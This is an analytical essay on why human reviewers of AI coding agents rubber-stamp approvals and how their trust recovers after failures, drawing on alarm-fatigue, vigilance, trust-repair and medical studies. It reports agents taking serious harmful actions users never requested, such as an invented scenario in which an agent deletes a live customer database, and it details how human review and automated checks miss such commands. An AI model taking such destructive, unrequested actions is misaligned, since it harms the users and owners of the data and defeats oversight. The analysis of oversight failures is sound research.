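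More recent work has not settled the question. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, describes a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance and more overrides than those who received fewer than 10. But the nurses rated their own vigilance, and those with more alerts may have had harder shifts. The review also credits Ancker and colleagues with a theory that alerts shift clinicians from careful to automatic thinking, but their 2017 paper did not test this.

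Hospital staff often say they ignore alerts because the alerts are irrelevant or badly timed. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, an interview study from February 2026, staff described quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record for another purpose. One participant said the hospital's alerts were too poor to rely on, "so there's no fatigue involved there". This person had stopped using the alerts without being tired of them. An engineering manager who asked only whether the team felt overwhelmed would miss this kind of disuse.

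Both explanations are probably right about different failures. The students deliberately ignored alarms that were nearly always false, whereas the staff who could not remember hearing an alarm in 2010 had apparently not decided to ignore it. If the engineers are worn out by seeing the same warning, a new design or a rest might help, but if they have correctly learned that 0.6% of alarms are real, they will learn it again from the new design. After one hospital removed irrelevant alerts, its pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%, a small improvement.

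### Tornadoes and aircraft

Outside hospitals, field studies have often found a weak cry-wolf effect or none. About three in four tornado warnings in the United States are false alarms. Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the south-eastern states and compared their answers with five years of warnings in their counties. The share of false alarms in a county did not predict whether people took protective action after a warning. Respondents overestimated the warnings' accuracy, and those who thought false alarms were more common were more likely, not less, to take protective action.

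*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) found that American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of warnings were false alarms. The effect was large, and it remained after the study controlled for the strength and frequency of tornadoes and the length of advance warning. Deaths and injuries are more reliable evidence than people's own accounts of what they did, but areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the analysis did not capture.

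People may also fail to notice tornado false alarms. A family that shelters in a basement while a storm passes may never learn whether a tornado formed, and the next warning may be months away. A siren that everyone knows was wrong could make people more likely to ignore the next one. In Carnation, where a siren had repeatedly sounded by mistake, a resident told Nautilus that if it went off again she would wait and try to find out whether it was real. UCL Warning Research Centre's *False alarms and near misses* (2023) advises agencies that transparency can reduce scepticism about a warning and its source. The engineers see hundreds of alarms a day and can look up what each command did, so they are more like the people of Carnation than the family in the basement.

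Air traffic controllers offer a closer comparison, because monitoring is their job. American control centres have software that warns controllers when two aircraft are on course to come too close. *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined radar data around 495 of these alerts, 45% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts did not ignore more true alerts or respond to them more slowly. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

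The controllers could do that because they were watching the same aircraft as the software. Like the students who could open an image of the container, they had their own evidence and did not have to trust the alert. An engineer who first reads a command when the monitor flags it has no such evidence beforehand. The controllers' alerts were also right about half the time, by the definition Wickens and colleagues used. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings in the same type of centre were a nuisance.

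Some systems produce a far higher share of false alarms. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) covers 315 conflict alerts from a West African control system over 11 months. Experts judged 313 of them to be false. That leaves two real alerts, or 0.6%, the same share as the engineers would get from their more sensitive monitor. The American controllers had a good record with alerts that were right about half the time, but that is weak evidence that anyone would keep responding when only 0.6% are real.

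## Why does approval become automatic when agents rarely fail?

People check less closely when they get too many alarms, but also when the system they supervise nearly always works. Before the deletion, the engineers had seen months of harmless commands. If two of the fleet's 10,000 daily commands would do harm, an engineer who spent 17 seconds on each command would find a harmful one about once every 24 hours of reading, or three working days.

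### Attention goes to other work

In research on automation, complacency means monitoring a system less closely than it needs because it usually works. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that complacency occurs when people handle several tasks at once and their manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Both experts and novices showed it, and practice alone did not eliminate it.

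Having other work to do can make people worse at catching an automated system's mistakes. In an experiment by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), people steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automated system checked for malfunctions and sometimes missed one. After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had kept the same reliability throughout were much worse at noticing its misses than people whose automation alternated between high and low reliability. When monitoring was their only task, people noticed the misses very well whether or not the reliability varied.

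An engineer who approves an agent's commands while writing her own code is in a similar position to someone who monitors an automated system while flying an aircraft. Checking each command takes attention away from her other work, and most checks find nothing wrong, so automatic approval is less a character fault than the word "complacency" suggests.

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry or when the AI had been doing well. Some did so on purpose. Others realised only afterwards, including one who began verifying things again after an AI cited an article that did not exist.

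### Rare problems are easier to miss

Even people whose only job is to look for something miss it more often when it is rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated it in 2005 with pictures somewhat like airport security X-rays. Searchers missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. Wolfe and colleagues proposed that each correct "nothing there" leads people to end the next search a little sooner, until they stop before they would normally have found a target.

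In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Fleck and Mitroff (2007) suspected that people often saw the target, but only after pressing the wrong key. They had 20 young adults look for a tool, such as a hammer, among up to 17 other objects. Half could press a key to reverse their previous answer.

| Pictures with a tool | Missed, no correction key | Missed, with key, before corrections | Missed, with key, after corrections |
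|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 8% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 27% | 10% |

When people had the key, the remaining differences could have been due to chance. People without it slowed down after missing a rare tool, even though nobody had told them about the miss, so some of them had probably noticed it. An engineer who clicks "approve" too fast may also notice her mistake, but this helps only if she can still withdraw the approval, and the agent that deleted the customer database needed only seconds.

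Haste doesn't explain all the misses. When Wolfe and colleagues later penalised people for answering too fast, miss rates stayed relatively high. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) describes two changes that usually occur together. People want stronger evidence before they report a target, and they stop searching sooner.

A newer experiment suggests that mind wandering helps explain why people miss rare targets. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, analysed data from 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of displays for some people and in 50% for others. After a quarter of the searches, people reported whether they had been thinking about the task. They were less accurate when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses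 mind wandering accounted for most of the low-prevalence effect. The experiment did not control when people's minds wandered, so tiredness, for example, might have caused both the wandering and the errors.

People whose minds had wandered took longer to report that a display contained no letter T. If the same is true of approvals, an engineer who pauses for a long time before clicking may not have been reading.

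Fleck and Mitroff doubted that hasty answers explained misses in radiology, where a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an image. Rarity still seems to matter there. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) tested expert readers of breast scans during ordinary clinical work. According to HealthManagement's *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* (2013), the readers missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half had cancer, they missed 12%. They may have been more alert in that session, but the result is consistent with the laboratory work. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings for airport screeners and for drivers watching for hazards.

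The rarity of each kind of target matters too. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a mobile game in which players screened luggage for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may simply have been harder to recognise, but the result suggests that an engineer who often catches agents writing to the wrong folder could still miss a rare command that deletes live data.

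Reading a command is different from searching a picture, and none of the laboratory studies used a base rate as low as 0.02%. The best source of evidence about approvals is a company that sells a coding agent.

### One dangerous command among many

Users of Anthropic's coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts. Anthropic's earlier post *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported a figure of 93% and called the problem "approval fatigue". To test whether people who approve so many prompts would stop a harmful command, the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a study they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

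Of the 1,053 testers, 143 (13.6%) stopped the command. Anthropic's automated check blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. The number of commands stopped by both the testers and the check can be calculated from the published counts.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Automated check blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Automated check allowed it | 6 | 110 |

Adding a human reviewer to the automated check would have raised the number of commands stopped only from 937 to 943, because the testers caught just 5% of the commands that the check let through, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

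Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the automated check's rate stayed flat. This suggests that approval became a habit, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to approve from the start. Habit formed during the session also can't explain most of the failures, because about 83% of testers who saw the command early still approved it.

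Anthropic sells the product whose automated check did so well, and it published these results to explain why it was making that check the default. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and had no code of their own to lose. They knew someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Some may have read the command and reasonably decided it could do no harm there. An engineer responsible for a customer database would probably do better than 13.6%, but the study can't show how much better.

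Anthropic also doesn't say how often the testers or the check refused harmless commands in the study, which matters because a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. The earlier post reports that a previous version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 harmless real actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission. Anthropic concluded that the check should not replace careful human review of changes to high-stakes systems, and the later announcement still advises users to review those changes themselves.

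Records of real work give some support to the tester study. Anthropic had an AI model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% included a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. The share was 2.4% with the automated check. However, users chose their own mode, and those who approved by hand may have done so because their work was riskier.

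Many users had stopped seeing some of the prompts. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. About 5% of users allowed any command, and another 43% had rules that were just as permissive in effect. For example, some rules allowed any Python program to run, and a Python program can delete a database just as a direct command can. The share of users with such rules was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. At some time, 62% had switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

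A user whose settings allow every Python program has decided in advance not to check those programs. Clicking "approve" without reading is a less open form of the same choice, because the records still show the user as a reviewer.

### When people check and still miss the fault

The 36 participants in Dissanayake and colleagues' main experiment checked the agent's work but still missed most of the faults. Each used a coding agent to write short Python functions, and the code had to pass a set of automatic tests before they could hand it over. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions. Depending on the task, the agent's code was correct, had a defect that made the tests fail, or had a silent defect that did not make them fail.

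One task was to add up a gym member's charges. The silent defect ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. To catch it, a participant had to enter a charge with an equal refund and notice that the balance was not zero, or spot the mistake in the code. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose it.

Across 71 tasks with silent defects, participants went beyond the required tests in all but six. The table shows how far their checking got.

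| What the participant did | Tasks, of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could expose the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect from that evidence | 30 |
| Went on to fix it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects by other routes, bringing the total to 28 (39%). The largest group of missed defects came from general checks, such as rerunning an example or asking the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In five tasks, people tested for a plausible problem that was not there, and in another five they had the evidence on the screen but did not see what it meant.

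Participants rarely suspected that they had missed anything. In 34 of the 43 cases where they left a defect unfixed and gave a confidence rating, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed the defect, compared with 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it. When they fixed the defect, they also went without typing for 62% of the time, compared with 43% in the other tasks, perhaps because they were reading and thinking. A keystroke log would therefore be a poor measure of how carefully someone checked the code.

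Programming skill helped more than experience with agents. Beginners fixed 17% of silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, while people who often delegated work to AI did no better than those who seldom did. The type of defect made an even larger difference. Participants fixed 75% of the refund errors but only 8% of those in a class timetable task, where the code wrongly merged back-to-back classes. Their average confidence was above 4 on both tasks.

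Participants saw the results of their first three tasks before starting the last three, and the share of silent defects they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Their checks were better targeted and they understood the results better, but they were no more likely to do extra checks. Practice may explain part of the improvement, since everyone had already done three tasks by then.

A visible failure also seemed to make people check more carefully, though perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a task whose tests had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. Overall, participants fixed about the same share of silent defects before a visible failure (39%) as after one (40%).

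The tasks were short, the researchers had planted the defects, and one participant said the work felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. People may check more carefully when a mistake would have consequences for them. But extra effort alone would not have helped someone who kept rerunning an example that contained no refund.

### What an approval rate cannot show

When agents rarely fail, careful and careless reviewers should both approve almost every command. If two commands in 10,000 are harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.98% and someone who never reads them approves 100%. A reviewer who approves 97% refuses 300 commands but could still approve both harmful ones. Anthropic infers from its 97% approval rate that many users click by reflex, but the tester study is better evidence for that than the approval rate.

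Users reject 39% of plans, but this doesn't prove that they check plans for danger, because a plan gives them more to disagree with, such as its length.

Changing the settings can also change the approval rate, even when the reviewer's judgement stays the same. Suppose an engineer receives 1,000 requests and refuses 30, for an approval rate of 97%. She then writes a rule that lets 900 of the harmless commands run without her approval. She still refuses the same 30 commands, but now out of 100, so her approval rate drops to 70% and she looks like a much stricter reviewer.

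To learn why a harmful command got through, the team has to find out what the reviewer looked at and whether it could have revealed the fault. Suppose one of the engineers approved the command that deleted the database. If the command plainly named the live system and she clicked without reading, she was rubber-stamping, which means approving an action without an examination that could have led to rejection. But if the command named only a test system, and nothing indicated that the password also opened the live one, she could have read every word and still approved it. More time for each request might help in the first case, but in the second she needs to see which database the password opens.

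## How does trust recover, and what prevents it?

People usually regain trust in a machine after a failure if they keep seeing it work properly. If they stop using it, trust returns slowly or not at all, because they no longer see its successes. Trust can also return while the fault is still there. How far the six engineers' trust recovers depends partly on whether they shut the agents down after the deletion and partly on what they learn about its cause.

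### A fault in a juice plant

Lee and Moray (1992) studied how trust recovers, using their simulated pasteurisation plant. According to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation* (Rodriguez Rodriguez, Bustamante Orellana and colleagues, 2023), participants made orange juice in 60 trials over three days and could run the plant by hand or use automatic controllers. They rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each trial. During a fault, the plant delivered more or less than the operator had set, typically by 15% to 35%.

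Trust dropped when a fault occurred and climbed back gradually after it ended. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, reports that the effects of both brief and continuing faults spread over several trials. Lee and Moray fitted an equation to the ratings, which Raeth and Reising (1998), in *Building the LEM2*R3 Model of Pilot Trust and Dynamic Workload Allocation*, later adapted for pilots. With rounded numbers, it is

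T = 0.57T′ + 0.062P − 0.013P′ − 0.74F + 0.30F′

where T is trust, P is performance as a percentage of the best possible, F is the size of the fault on a scale from 0 (none) to 4, and a prime marks the value from the trial before. The first term means that more than half of a person's trust carries over from one trial to the next, so present trust depends on past trust as well as on current performance.

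If performance stays at 80%, trust settles at 9.1. One trial with the largest fault lowers it to 6.2, and it then rises to 8.6 in the next trial and 8.8 in the one after. If the fault continues, trust falls to 5.6 in the second trial and levels off near 5.0. A real fault would usually reduce performance as well, so trust would fall further.

People can also regain trust in a machine with a lasting fault. According to Lee and See, trust declines until operators understand the fault and learn to work around it.

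The deletion could be a brief fault or a lasting one. The agent went back to normal work afterward, which looks like a brief fault. But if it still uses passwords without checking what they open, the fault is lasting and appears only in certain jobs, so the engineers can't tell which kind it is by counting the days since the deletion.

The equation describes the juice plant well, but it may not apply elsewhere. Rodriguez Rodriguez and colleagues point out that it doesn't explain why trust should be a simple sum of these terms. It also leaves out whether the operator was using the automation at the time.

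### Early failures and unpredictable ones

A failure seems to do more lasting damage if it comes early. Lee and See cite a 1998 study by Fox and Boehm-Davis in which people trusted and used automation less than its later performance warranted when it started out unreliable and then improved. Trust held up better when automation started well and got worse. By that pattern, the engineers' trust would recover faster from a deletion after six good months than from one in the first week, when they had seen little else. In Chen's survival games, AI models that checked their teammates also monitored a culprit longer after two failures in a row.

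Timing affects what people do as well as how they feel. In *Effects of changing reliability on trust of robot systems* (Desai, Medvedev and colleagues, 2012), people worked with a robot whose reliability sometimes dropped. The drops affected their trust in the robot, as well as when and how often they switched its level of autonomy. Participants' trust followed their own actions more closely than the robot's performance. An engineer who feels she handled an incident well might therefore regain trust sooner than a colleague who saw the same agent do the same work.

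A fault's predictability can affect trust as much as its size. Lee and See describe experiments in which a small fault with unpredictable results lowered trust more than a large, constant error. People even used faulty automation if they knew about the fault beforehand. The engineers could probably go back to using an agent that always mishandles one kind of password, since they can keep passwords of that kind away from it. An agent that deletes something once a year for no reason they can find will be harder to trust again.

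### Apologies, explanations, denials and promises

Researchers have also tested whether a machine can win back trust by apologising, explaining the cause of the failure, denying fault by blaming something else, or promising to do better. The results conflict. *A theoretical model to explain mixed effects of trust repair strategies* (2023) criticises the field for running experiments without a theory of how repair works, and proposes one to explain some of the disagreement.

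Esterwood and Robert had 240 people work with a robot that made three mistakes and tried to repair trust after each. None of the four repair strategies tested fully restored trust after the third mistake, according to *Robot*, a University of Michigan School of Information article about the experiment. The experiment tested what the robot said after failing, so it can't show whether a long run of good work would have restored trust.

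In another study by the same two researchers (abstract in the research archive CPS-VO), how well a repair worked also depended partly on the person's attitude, and this effect changed over three successive violations. Attitude mattered most when the repair was a promise. That seems reasonable, because a promise asks the listener to believe a forecast without offering evidence about the past. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) found that people's perceptions of a robot also depended on the type of failure, the order of failures and whether the robot showed awareness of them.

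The timing of an apology also matters. *When Should a Robot Apologize* (Nayyar and Wagner, 2018) found that delayed trust repair worked better than early repair, as earlier research had suggested. This may be because a delayed apology is fresh in the person's mind when they next decide whether to rely on the robot. For the engineers, that decision comes when the agent next requests database access, which is a bad time for an apology to reassure them.

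A coding agent can produce any of these messages in seconds. An explanation is potentially the most useful because, unlike an apology or a promise, it gives the engineers something to check. For example, if the agent reports that the password opened the live system, they can try the password on a copy.

### Why an unused agent stays distrusted

Good work can rebuild trust only if somebody sees it. Lee and See point out that people are unlikely to use a system they distrust, and if they don't use it, they learn little about what it can do. In the invented fleet, an engineer sees the deletion and lowers her estimate of the agent's reliability, perhaps too far. She then gives it no more clean-up jobs, so she never sees it do one properly. A month later her estimate is still low, even if the agent would now do every job correctly.

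Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, argue that people and organisations can look timid or resistant to change simply because they learn from experience and avoid whatever has gone badly. They call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, nor on a cold one.

The effect biases people's judgment because they correct only some of their mistakes. If an engineer has 40 equally good agents that each get 90% of jobs right, and she drops any agent that fails at least two of its first five jobs, she will drop about three through bad luck. She will think those three succeed at most 60% of the time, and because she no longer uses them, she will never find out otherwise. About 24 others will get all five jobs right, and she may think they are perfect, but she keeps using them, so later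 failures will correct her. She ends up underrating some agents and overrating none, even though she judged each one on what she saw.

An engineer can keep underrating agents even if she doesn't stop using them completely. Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to people who use an option less when they think it is worse. If she gives a distrusted agent one job a week and a trusted agent 20, she will take much longer to notice that she has underrated the distrusted one.

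### A run of the model

*Extending the Decision Field Theory to Model Operators' Reliance on Automation* (Gao and Lee, 2006) models this loop mathematically, with three steps in each round.

1. The operator updates her belief about how well the automation works. If she can see its performance, her belief moves towards what she sees. If she can't, it drifts slowly back to what she believed at the start.
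2. Her trust moves part of the way towards her belief: T = (1 − s)T′ + sB, where B is the belief, T′ is her previous trust and s is the share of the gap that trust closes in one round.
3. She compares her trust with her confidence in doing the job herself. If trust is lower by more than a set threshold, she takes over. If it is higher by more than that threshold, she hands the job back. In between, she carries on as before.

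The gap between the two switching points means that people need more trust to resume using automation than to continue using it.

In this invented run, each round is a day and all values are between 0 and 1. The agent performs at 0.9 every day except the day of the deletion, when it scores 0. The engineer's trust and belief both start at 0.9, and her confidence in doing the job by hand stays at 0.6. With a threshold of 0.1, she stops relying on the agent when her trust falls below 0.5 and resumes when it rises above 0.7. Two settings come from Gao and Lee: each day, trust closes half of its gap to belief, and a belief with no new information closes 2% of the gap to its starting value. When the engineer can see the agent's work, her belief matches its performance the day before. The run leaves out the full model's random fluctuations.

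| Days after the deletion | Trust if she sees none of the agent's work | Trust if she sees all of it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.13 | 0.79 |
| 5 | 0.08 | 0.87 |
| 20 | 0.27 | 0.90 |
| 77 | 0.70 | 0.90 |

In both versions, the engineer stops relying on the agent on day 1. If she can see its work, she resumes on day 3. If she can't, she resumes on day 77, when her trust just passes 0.7. The agent makes no further mistakes, but her trust keeps falling until day 5 because it is still adjusting to her low opinion of the agent.

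Her trust eventually recovers only because her old opinion returns, not because of anything the agent did in those 77 days. If she had started with a belief of 0.7 or lower, she would never have gone back to the agent in this run, however well it worked. In the full model, a random fluctuation might send her back sooner.

Gao and Lee use the same difference to explain why experiments disagree about recovery. In Lee and Moray's plant, operators could judge the automatic pump only while using it, and their trust did not fully recover when the pump became more reliable. In some other studies, people returned to automation as soon as it worked again. The results may differ partly because of whether people could watch the automation while they weren't using it, but Gao and Lee tested this only in simulation. They had checked the model against an experiment with 24 people in a similar plant, where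 it accounted for 74% to 79% of the variation in how much people used the automation. They chose some of the model's settings to fit those data, so the good fit is only modest evidence.

People may also have practical reasons to be slow to start using automation again. Raeth and Reising quote the researcher Victor Riley's suggestion that a pilot who can do a task by hand will switch failed automation off quickly and switch it back on more slowly, because the failure matters more to the pilot than the recovery. The six engineers can do some clean-up jobs by hand, so they could easily leave the agent off for months. They would have to keep using agents for most other work, so they would see how those agents perform.

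Continued use might also help explain why experienced users were more willing to delegate again after a failure than people who had only imagined one. The experienced users may have seen the agent work well since the failure.

### Keeping the agent at work under full checking

An overseer can stop relying on an agent without stopping its work. Gao and Lee give the example of air traffic controllers, who can see how the radar is working even when they don't accept what it shows. By contrast, people have to use a photocopier's automatic sorter to find out whether it works. A coding agent that runs its own commands resembles the sorter. If the agent has to propose each command and wait for an engineer to read it, the agent becomes more like the radar, and the engineer can follow the right-hand column of the table.

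Lee found that operators monitored automation more often when they didn't trust it. This kind of distrust can correct itself, because the extra monitoring would show operators that the automation had improved. If they switch the automation off, they lose the chance to see this.

Each of the 40 agents runs about 250 commands a day, so at one minute per command an engineer would need more than four hours a day to check one agent fully. The team could find time to fully check clean-up jobs, but not everything the fleet does.

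The engineers also have to record the mistakes they catch. Suppose an agent proposes ten delete commands, and an engineer corrects two of them before they run. All ten jobs end well, but the agent got only eight right. If the team looks only at whether anything was lost, it will credit the agent with the engineer's corrections and come to trust it too much.

A few good days are weak evidence against a rare fault. In the model, the engineer goes back to the agent after only two good days because she can see its performance clearly each day. A tendency to delete live data would be much harder to see. The agent had worked well for months before the deletion, and the fault may have been there throughout.

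### When trust returns but the fault remains

People sometimes rely on a machine again after it fails, even when nobody has fixed it or tried to restore their trust. Robinette and colleagues demonstrated this in *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016). A robot guided each participant to a meeting room, and for half of them it did the job badly. Minutes later, a fire alarm went off and artificial smoke filled the hallway. The robot pointed towards an unfamiliar exit, although participants could have left the way they came in. All 26 followed the robot, including those who had just seen it fail.

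The experiment was small, but its result is hard to dismiss as chance. All 13 participants who saw the robot fail still followed it, which would happen only about 5% of the time if 80% of people would follow a robot that had just failed. In further small trials, the robot pointed to a dark room with no visible exit, and most participants still did not leave the way they had come in.

This seems to contradict an earlier result from two of the same researchers. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette and Wagner (2015) found a significant loss of trust after a single failure in a navigation task. Perhaps the alarm and the smoke made people look for any guidance, or perhaps they assumed a robot in a real emergency must know the way out. Either way, the engineers shouldn't assume that a bad failure will keep them cautious. When a customer's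 system is down and an agent offers to fix it, the engineer on duty may approve a command she would otherwise have refused.

Explanations can also lead people to trust a system too much. In the camouflaged-soldier experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, students who knew why the aid might err trusted it more even when it did not deserve it. The engineers could make the same mistake after a thorough investigation. A clear report on the shared password would make the deletion easier to understand and probably less frightening, but until someone withdraws the password, another agent could delete the database in the same way.

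Once trust has returned, people may also miss the evidence that it is too high. Lee and See note that operators monitor highly trusted automation less often, so their trust can keep growing despite occasional faults. The hot stove effect depends on people discovering their overestimates by using the machine, but an engineer who relies on an agent without reading its work will discover only the failures that are obvious without checking. She could go on trusting an agent for months after it wrote a faulty login check.

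## Do overseers swing between approving everything and rejecting everything?

None of the documented cases involving AI agents shows overseers swinging fully between approving everything and rejecting everything, though most are only a few months old. Several organisations have imposed broad restrictions after incidents. A team's checking might swing because trust can fall too far after a failure and then return while the fault remains. Doctors become more cautious after one bad outcome, sometimes for days and sometimes for a year, but they change only a small share of their decisions.

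### What a swing would look like

In a swing, the six engineers would reject more of everything after the deletion, harmless documentation edits as well as delete commands. Some weeks later, their rejection rates would drop back to the old level, although nobody had made the agents safer. Alternatively, rejections might rise and stay high (a restriction that stays) or hardly move (no lasting change). The table gives invented rejection rates for each pattern before the deletion, one week after and three months after.

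| Pattern | Documentation edits rejected | Delete commands rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Swing | 1%, then 30%, then 1% | 5%, then 60%, then 5% |
| Restriction that stays | 1%, then 30%, then 30% | 5%, then 60%, then 60% |
| No lasting change | 1%, then 1%, then 1% | 5%, then 6%, then 5% |

A team that compares only the first and last approval rates can't tell a swing from no change. It also needs separate rates for low-risk and high-risk actions. If the engineers reject more delete commands but no more documentation edits, and then reject fewer delete commands once someone has withdrawn the shared password, they are responding to the risk rather than swinging.

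When there are few rejections, chance alone can produce any of these patterns. If the agents propose 200 delete commands a week and the engineers normally reject 5%, they will reject about ten. Sixteen rejections the following week could be chance. A steady rejection rate also doesn't prove that the engineers reviewed commands equally carefully each week.

### A year of caution about warfarin

The best evidence of a lasting reaction comes from medicine. Warfarin, a blood thinner, lowers the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, but it can cause serious bleeding. A doctor who prescribes it is like an engineer who approves a useful but risky command.

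*Impact of adverse events on prescribing warfarin in patients with atrial fibrillation* (Choudhry, Anderson and colleagues, 2006) used Ontario health records to find doctors who had a patient admitted to hospital with serious bleeding while taking warfarin. For each doctor, the study compared two other patients with atrial fibrillation, one treated in the 90 days before the bleed and one in the 90 days after. It then repeated the comparison with patients treated in three later periods. Because the study compared each doctor's prescribing before and after the bleed, a doctor's general preference for warfarin couldn't explain the result.

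Among the 530 doctors in the first comparison, 48.5% of the earlier patients and 41.9% of the later ones received warfarin. The table shows the change in the odds of receiving warfarin (the number of patients who got it divided by the number who didn't), adjusted for the patients' other risks. The last column converts each change in odds into a share of patients, starting from the 48% who received warfarin before the bleed.

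| Days after the bleed | Doctors | Odds compared with before | Implied share given warfarin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 90 | 530 | 0.79 | 42% |
| 91–180 | 521 | 0.60 | 36% |
| 181–270 | 488 | 0.61 | 36% |
| 271–360 | 469 | 0.72 | 40% |

The doctors were still prescribing less warfarin at the end of the year. The rise from 36% to 40% might be the start of a return to normal, but the estimates are too imprecise to tell, and the study ended there. So far, the reaction looks more like a lasting restriction than a swing. The reaction was also larger after three months than at first, perhaps because some doctors did not learn of the bleed right away.

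Differences in the patients don't seem to explain the change. About 92% were at high risk of stroke both before and after the bleed, and the doctors kept prescribing ACE inhibitors, an unrelated kind of heart drug, at about the same rate. Records of this kind can't rule out that something else happened to these doctors at the same time. The study also didn't separate patients by bleeding risk, so it can't show whether doctors became cautious with everyone or mainly with those most likely to bleed.

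Doctors did not react in the opposite direction when a patient who was not taking warfarin had a stroke. The 704 doctors in this group did not significantly change how often they prescribed warfarin to their other patients in any of the four periods, although the study could easily have missed an increase in the odds of less than 30%. Doctors had plenty of strokes to learn from, since the full set of records includes 8,720 patients who had strokes while off warfarin and 3,921 who had serious bleeds while on a blood thinner. These counts don't show which choice was riskier, because more patients may have been off the drug than on it.

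Choudhry and colleagues suggest that doctors regret harm they caused by acting more than harm they allowed by not acting. If engineers feel the same way, they will refuse more commands after losing a database, but they won't refuse fewer after their refusals block useful work.

### Three days of caution about births

Doctors who deliver babies react to a complication for a much shorter time. Manasvini Singh (2021) studied more than 86,000 births at two hospitals to see whether a complication in one delivery changed how the same doctor handled the next. *Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery room* (Li and Colby, 2021), a commentary published alongside the study, describes a pattern called win-stay/lose-shift, in which people keep a method that has just worked and drop one that has just failed.

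Patient Safety Solutions' *Cognitive Biases and Heuristics in the Delivery Room* (2021) reports that after complications in a vaginal delivery, doctors were up to 3.6% more likely to deliver the next baby by caesarean section. After complications in a caesarean, they were up to 3.4% more likely to choose a vaginal delivery. It also cites Singh's estimate that this switching amounts to about 23 potentially inappropriate caesareans and 50 potentially inappropriate vaginal deliveries a year at each hospital. Those two counts are less certain than the switching, because it is hard to judge from billing codes whether a particular delivery was inappropriate.

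Only a complication in the immediately preceding delivery made a difference, and only if it had happened within the past 72 hours. Complications two, three or four patients earlier had no effect. More severe complications produced more switching. The result held when Singh accounted for doctors' tiredness and planned caesareans, and across 2,560 versions of the statistical analysis. Nobody appears to have published a replication or a serious challenge.

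Switching was associated with slightly worse results for patients, including a higher chance that the mother or baby died. Li and Colby point out that the rule would make sense if consecutive patients were very similar, because the last delivery would then help predict the next. Women who see the same doctor one after the other usually aren't that similar. For the engineers, it could make sense to reject the next clean-up command from a copy of the agent that deleted the database, but not to reject a documentation edit from an agent on another model just because it came next in the queue.

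More experienced doctors switched more often, even though doctors who relied more on the rule had worse results over time.

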